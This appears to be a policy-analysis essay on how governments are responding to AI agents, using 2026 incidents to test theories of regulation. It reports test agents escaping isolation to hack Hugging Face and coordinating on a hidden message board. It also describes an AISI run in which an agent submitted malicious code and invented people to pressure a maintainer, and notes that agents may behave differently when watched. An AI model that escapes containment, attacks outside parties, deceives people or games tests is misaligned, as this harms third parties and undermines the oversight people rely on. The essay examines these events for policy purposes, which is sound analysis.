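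Events in the second half of 2026 give some early evidence of which course governments will take. Over the summer, agents being tested broke into other organizations' computers, and OpenAI and Meta began offering agents to the public in September.

### Break-ins during testing

On July 21 OpenAI announced that AI it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) describes a secret message board where thousands of agents had exchanged more than 70,000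 messages. It also reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee, with their current systems, that agents will stay inside their test environments.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude attacked three outside organizations during tests. Anthropic blames a configuration mistake for the four incidents it found. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the test system was connected to the open internet. Anthropic then searched its records, using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts, and found no other case as severe. An outside search would be more convincing, since Anthropic was checking its own tests with its own model.

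The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* describes a different kind of incident. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. On July 28, it discovered that in 10 of the runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

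Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but agents in ordinary use may behave this way much less often. AISI had switched off the developers' safety filters, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible within the rules. Most of the actions also came from one agent's sustained effort. AISI could not establish how far the agent understood that the people were real. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless judged the model's behavior severe.

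Stronger containment might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it would not have helped AISI, which had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI needed tighter limits on what the agents could do online and a monitor that could stop them while they worked. It has promised to add both.

### The lawsuit and the European inquiry

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew were dangerous, without their usual safeguards, in a flawed environment.

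Bonta relies on two general laws. One forbids unfair and deceptive business practices, and the other lets the state act against a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a whole community shares. California's newer AI law, SB 53, doesn't fit the break-in well because in most cases it requires a report of lost control only when someone is hurt.

He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of those counted as one violation, the penalty would be about 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. The penalty could be much larger if the court counted violations differently, for example by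 each misleading statement. Still, a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalty.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI also pointed to its technical report, to an independent report it had commissioned, and to its notices to affected organizations (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

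The case resembles California's dispute with the robotaxi company Cruise, which was also partly about candor. Bonta alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of at least 80 incidents. But the state acted faster against Cruise, suspending its permits 22 days after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Bonta sued 118 days after OpenAI announced the break-in. Because OpenAI had no permit for the state to suspend, it can keep testing unless a judge orders otherwise.

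The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. Stanciuc reports that the investigations could begin in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission had only asked for information and was still assessing the replies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the Commission sent its questions after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

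Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the cases as the first test of those rules. The test is hard because lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies at all, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions," but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and neither company planned to attack anyone. Stanciuc's article describes the possibility of instead treating the break-ins as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

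California regulates tests of self-driving cars once the cars enter a public road. A test of an agent can begin on a private network and reach the public by accident. The model may then be running without the safeguards that customers get. If the research exemption covers such accidents, the EU's strictest rules for models would not apply during some of the most dangerous tests.

### Dots and Muse

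OpenAI launched its personal agents, Dots, in September for customers on its more expensive plans. On December 2 it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, Fortune reported. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts that the user connects. Meta offers a competing agent called Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half.

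No American statute required either company to get government permission first. The federal review of new frontier models is voluntary, at least on paper, and it covers the model rather than the shopping assistant a company builds on it. The EU's rules for models don't require approval before release either. California's utilities commission took almost seven months to approve Waymo's latest expansion, several times as long as Muse took to gain its 10 million accounts.

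The agents did need permission from their users, who choose which accounts to connect. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, recognizes contracts made by "electronic agents" even if no person reviewed what they did. Its drafters had much simpler programs in mind, but a purchase by Dots is probably valid under it. Similarly, in 2011, laws written without self-driving cars in mind probably allowed them.

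There are good reasons to treat these products differently from the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The products come with safeguards that OpenAI removes for some of its tests, and customers can often return unwanted purchases. But if 10 million people were using the agent, a fault that affects one user in 10,000 would affect 1,000 people.

### Five predictions

Each explanation for how governments treated cars and language models leads to a prediction about agents that could turn out to be wrong.

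| Explanation | Prediction for agents |
|---|---|
| Public opinion | Governments get stricter only after the public becomes more worried |
| Visible harm | Governments take no serious action until an agent hurts someone |
| Lobbying | Large AI companies avoid binding action over their agents |
| Framing | Governments get strict only when they see agents as rogue machines |
| Existing law | Governments act first under laws they already have, and struggle where those laws leave gaps |

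It is easy to word a prediction to fit events that have already happened, so a prediction that fails is more informative than one that succeeds.

The prediction about public opinion fails for the first weeks after the break-in. In June, Pew found that Americans' concern about AI had barely changed since 2023. Two members of Congress had drafted most of the FRONTIER Act before the break-in, and they introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, which left almost no time for opinion to shift. Voters may have had more influence on the tougher bills that followed the November elections. Testing that would require survey answers to the same question about agents from before and after July.

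The prediction about visible harm also fails. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, yet California sued and the Commission began asking questions. Thomas Birkland's idea of a focusing event fits this case better, since it also covers events that only reveal possible harm. But the AISI incident also revealed possible harm, and the main response was AISI's decision to change its own tests. Two likely reasons are that the agents' worst attempts there failed, and that a government body had caused the problem and reported it within days.

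AI companies have so far avoided new federal legislation on agents, as the lobbying explanation predicts. The safety accord they signed in September is voluntary. But Congress passes few laws, and its members disagreed about overriding state rules, so lobbying may explain little of this outcome. Lobbying also didn't protect OpenAI from Bonta, who could sue without a vote in the legislature. Lobbying may work better against new laws than against the enforcement of existing ones.

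The evidence for the framing explanation is mixed. Scientific American's headline about the AISI incident, *AI agents went rogue again*, used the language of runaway machines, though no agent there had escaped. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control." But Bonta's complaint dismisses "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems" and treats the attack as an ordinary case of a careless company, so the prediction is wrong for the strictest action any American government took.

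The prediction about existing law fits best. Bonta used laws much older than chatbots, and the Commission used an AI law it already had, though the gap in that law makes the Commission's case difficult. Existing law helps explain how California acted, but not why it went further than Pennsylvania. Every state has some kind of consumer protection law, but Pennsylvania's attorney general joined others in demanding information from OpenAI, according to that office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

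### Rules and standards for agents

Several governments have begun writing guidance specifically for agents. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its subjects include security and how an agent can prove who it is acting for. NIST develops standards but cannot make companies follow them.

Singapore has published more practical advice. It issued a governance framework for agents in January and, after reports of agents acting in unintended ways, a testing kit in October, according to Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (2026). Companies use the kit to check which tools an agent used, what data it accessed and what decisions it made. The kit's four steps include identifying risks and designing tests, according to Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework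 and cyber resilience taskforce*. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that the government also announced a scheme to accredit testing firms.

A week earlier, Singapore's digital ministry had said that its existing guidelines already covered agents, according to Tan's *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (2026). CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reports that the ministry was also considering stronger safeguards for high-risk uses.

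The EU's AI Act doesn't mention agents by name, but when the Commission decides whether a model poses systemic risk, it can consider how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use. The Act's voluntary code of practice is more specific about incidents like the summer's. Companies that sign it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days.

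| Measure | What it does for agents | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Requires makers of the most advanced models to reduce risks and report serious incidents | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Sets out how to meet those duties, with deadlines | No, but following it helps show compliance |
| California's AB 316 | Stops companies from arguing in court that an AI acted on its own | Yes |
| NIST initiative | Develops standards on security and identity | No |
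| Singapore's framework and testing kit | Advise companies on limits, oversight and tests | No |

Both binding measures cover AI in general, and the measures written for agents are all voluntary. NHTSA did much the same with cars, offering voluntary guidance on driving software for years while its binding standards covered the equipment. A voluntary standard can still gain force if a court uses it to decide whether a company was careless, or if insurers and large customers demand it.

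### Levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (K. J. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs the work. At the next three, the user is a collaborator, a consultant, and then an approver whom the agent asks only about certain steps. At the highest level, the user is an observer who can do little except stop the agent.

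The SAE levels for cars also depend on the person's role, and this part transfers well to agents. It forces a company to say whether it expects someone to be watching. But a car's level applies only under stated conditions, and an agent may have no such limits. Unlike a driving system's level, an agent's can also change during a task if the user gets tired of approving each step and switches off the approval requests.

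The levels are also defined for one machine and one supervisor. An observer who could easily stop one agent might not notice what several hundred were planning together.

### Safety cases

A developer could write a safety case for an agent, like the one the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require for cars. The developer might argue, with test results for each step, that the agent cannot reach the internet, that a monitor would catch it if it did, and that a person could stop it in time. AISI's incident shows why a safety case would be useful. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. A safety case with an expiration date would have forced AISI to reassess that risk.

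A safety case is harder to support for an agent than for a car. Engineers can estimate how often a car's software will fail to recognize a school bus by testing it on more buses, because the misses aren't deliberate. But an agent with a difficult goal may search for the weakness that the safety case overlooked. It may also behave differently when a situation looks like a test, which would make good test results weaker evidence. A car's safety case can also use human drivers as a baseline, but an agent that reads thousands of web pages overnight has no obvious human equivalent.

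### Incident reports

Crash reporting works for self-driving cars because crashes are easy to recognize and somebody usually sees them. But according to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face days later, from Hugging Face. A reporting deadline has little effect on a company that doesn't know what its agents have done, so a rule for agents would also have to require monitoring and complete records.

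Regulators would also need to define an incident. OpenAI's two totals, 80 and 27, may differ because of concealment, as Bonta alleges, or partly because of a disagreement about what to count. Neither total shows how risky the tests were unless we also know how many tests there were. Regulators can divide car crashes by miles driven, but agent runs are harder to compare because a single run can last a minute or several days.

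Independent investigation should transfer better. After the Uber crash in Tempe, the NTSB reconstructed what the software had detected and when. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants similar investigations of agents, according to The Decoder. Investigators would be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for the origin of the behavior. The NTSB has legal powers to obtain evidence, but METR's researchers needed OpenAI's permission for the six days they worked on its premises.

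### License plates for agents

A license plate lets a witness connect a car to its owner without knowing anything about the driver. An identifier for an AI agent could likewise let a website that receives a fraudulent order connect the agent to its owner. Singapore's parliament discussed the idea on November 4, when a member proposed national digital identity infrastructure during a debate on responsibility for agents (AsiaOne, *"Who answers for AI agents?"*, 2026).

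Companies already disagree about whether agents should have to identify themselves. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browser can shop for its user, accusing it of disguising the agent as a human customer. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer should have the customer's rights. Amazon has its own reasons to keep rival shopping agents out, but any shop also has an ordinary interest in knowing whether a visitor is a program.

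The main weakness of identifiers is that they work best for agents that already follow the rules. One agent in AISI's test created several false identities. Police can stop a car that has no plate, but a website can't easily tell an unmarked agent from a person. To make the system reliable, websites might have to ask everyone for proof of identity, and people would lose much of their privacy online.

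### Who is the driver?

For a car that drives itself, Britain holds a company responsible, while Nevada's first regulations named the person who engaged the system.

Singapore's advice on personal agents is closer to Nevada's approach. On November 6 its cyber and digital agencies warned that users remain responsible for how they use these tools and may be liable for what the agents do, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act* (2026). Holding users liable is reasonable if they tell an agent to spam a competitor, but harsh if they asked for a cheap hotel and the agent did something no customer could have expected, since only the developer can inspect the model.

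In the Hugging Face case the answer is fairly simple, because OpenAI built the models, ran the tests and controlled the environment. In AISI's case Anthropic built the model, but AISI chose the task, switched off the filters and opened the connection. A consumer agent can involve more parties, such as a developer, a company that builds an app on the model, a user and a shop. If someone downloads an open model and changes it, the original developer may not know the agent exists.

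Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law leaves open how several companies should divide that liability. Britain's solution of naming one responsible company in advance could work for Dots or Muse, which each have an obvious provider, but not for every agent that someone assembles at home.

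### Signs to watch in 2027

In January, the Commission may decide whether to open its investigations. If it decides not to because of the research exemption, that will support the view that gaps in existing law limit what governments can do. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, and California can publish its first annual summary of incidents under SB 53 that month. If the summary has almost no entries, after a year in which OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times, that would suggest the law defines incidents too narrowly.

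In the first half of the year, the court in San Francisco may have to rule on whether California's nuisance law can cover AI testing, if OpenAI asks it to dismiss the case. A ruling for Bonta would give other states with similar laws a way to act without new legislation. The lobbying explanation can be tested in Congress during the same period by checking whether any bill that lets the government block a model still includes that power when it reaches a vote.

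Pew may ask its question about concern over AI again in the summer, as it has in June or August of recent years. Public opinion will look more important than it did in 2026 if concern rises sharply and new rules follow, and less important if legislators tighten the rules while concern stays near 50%.

**August 2.** The AI Act's grace period for older models ends.

The AI Act's delayed requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring, are due to start on December 2. An agent that screens job applicants would then need human oversight and records of its decisions, while one that only books flights generally would not.
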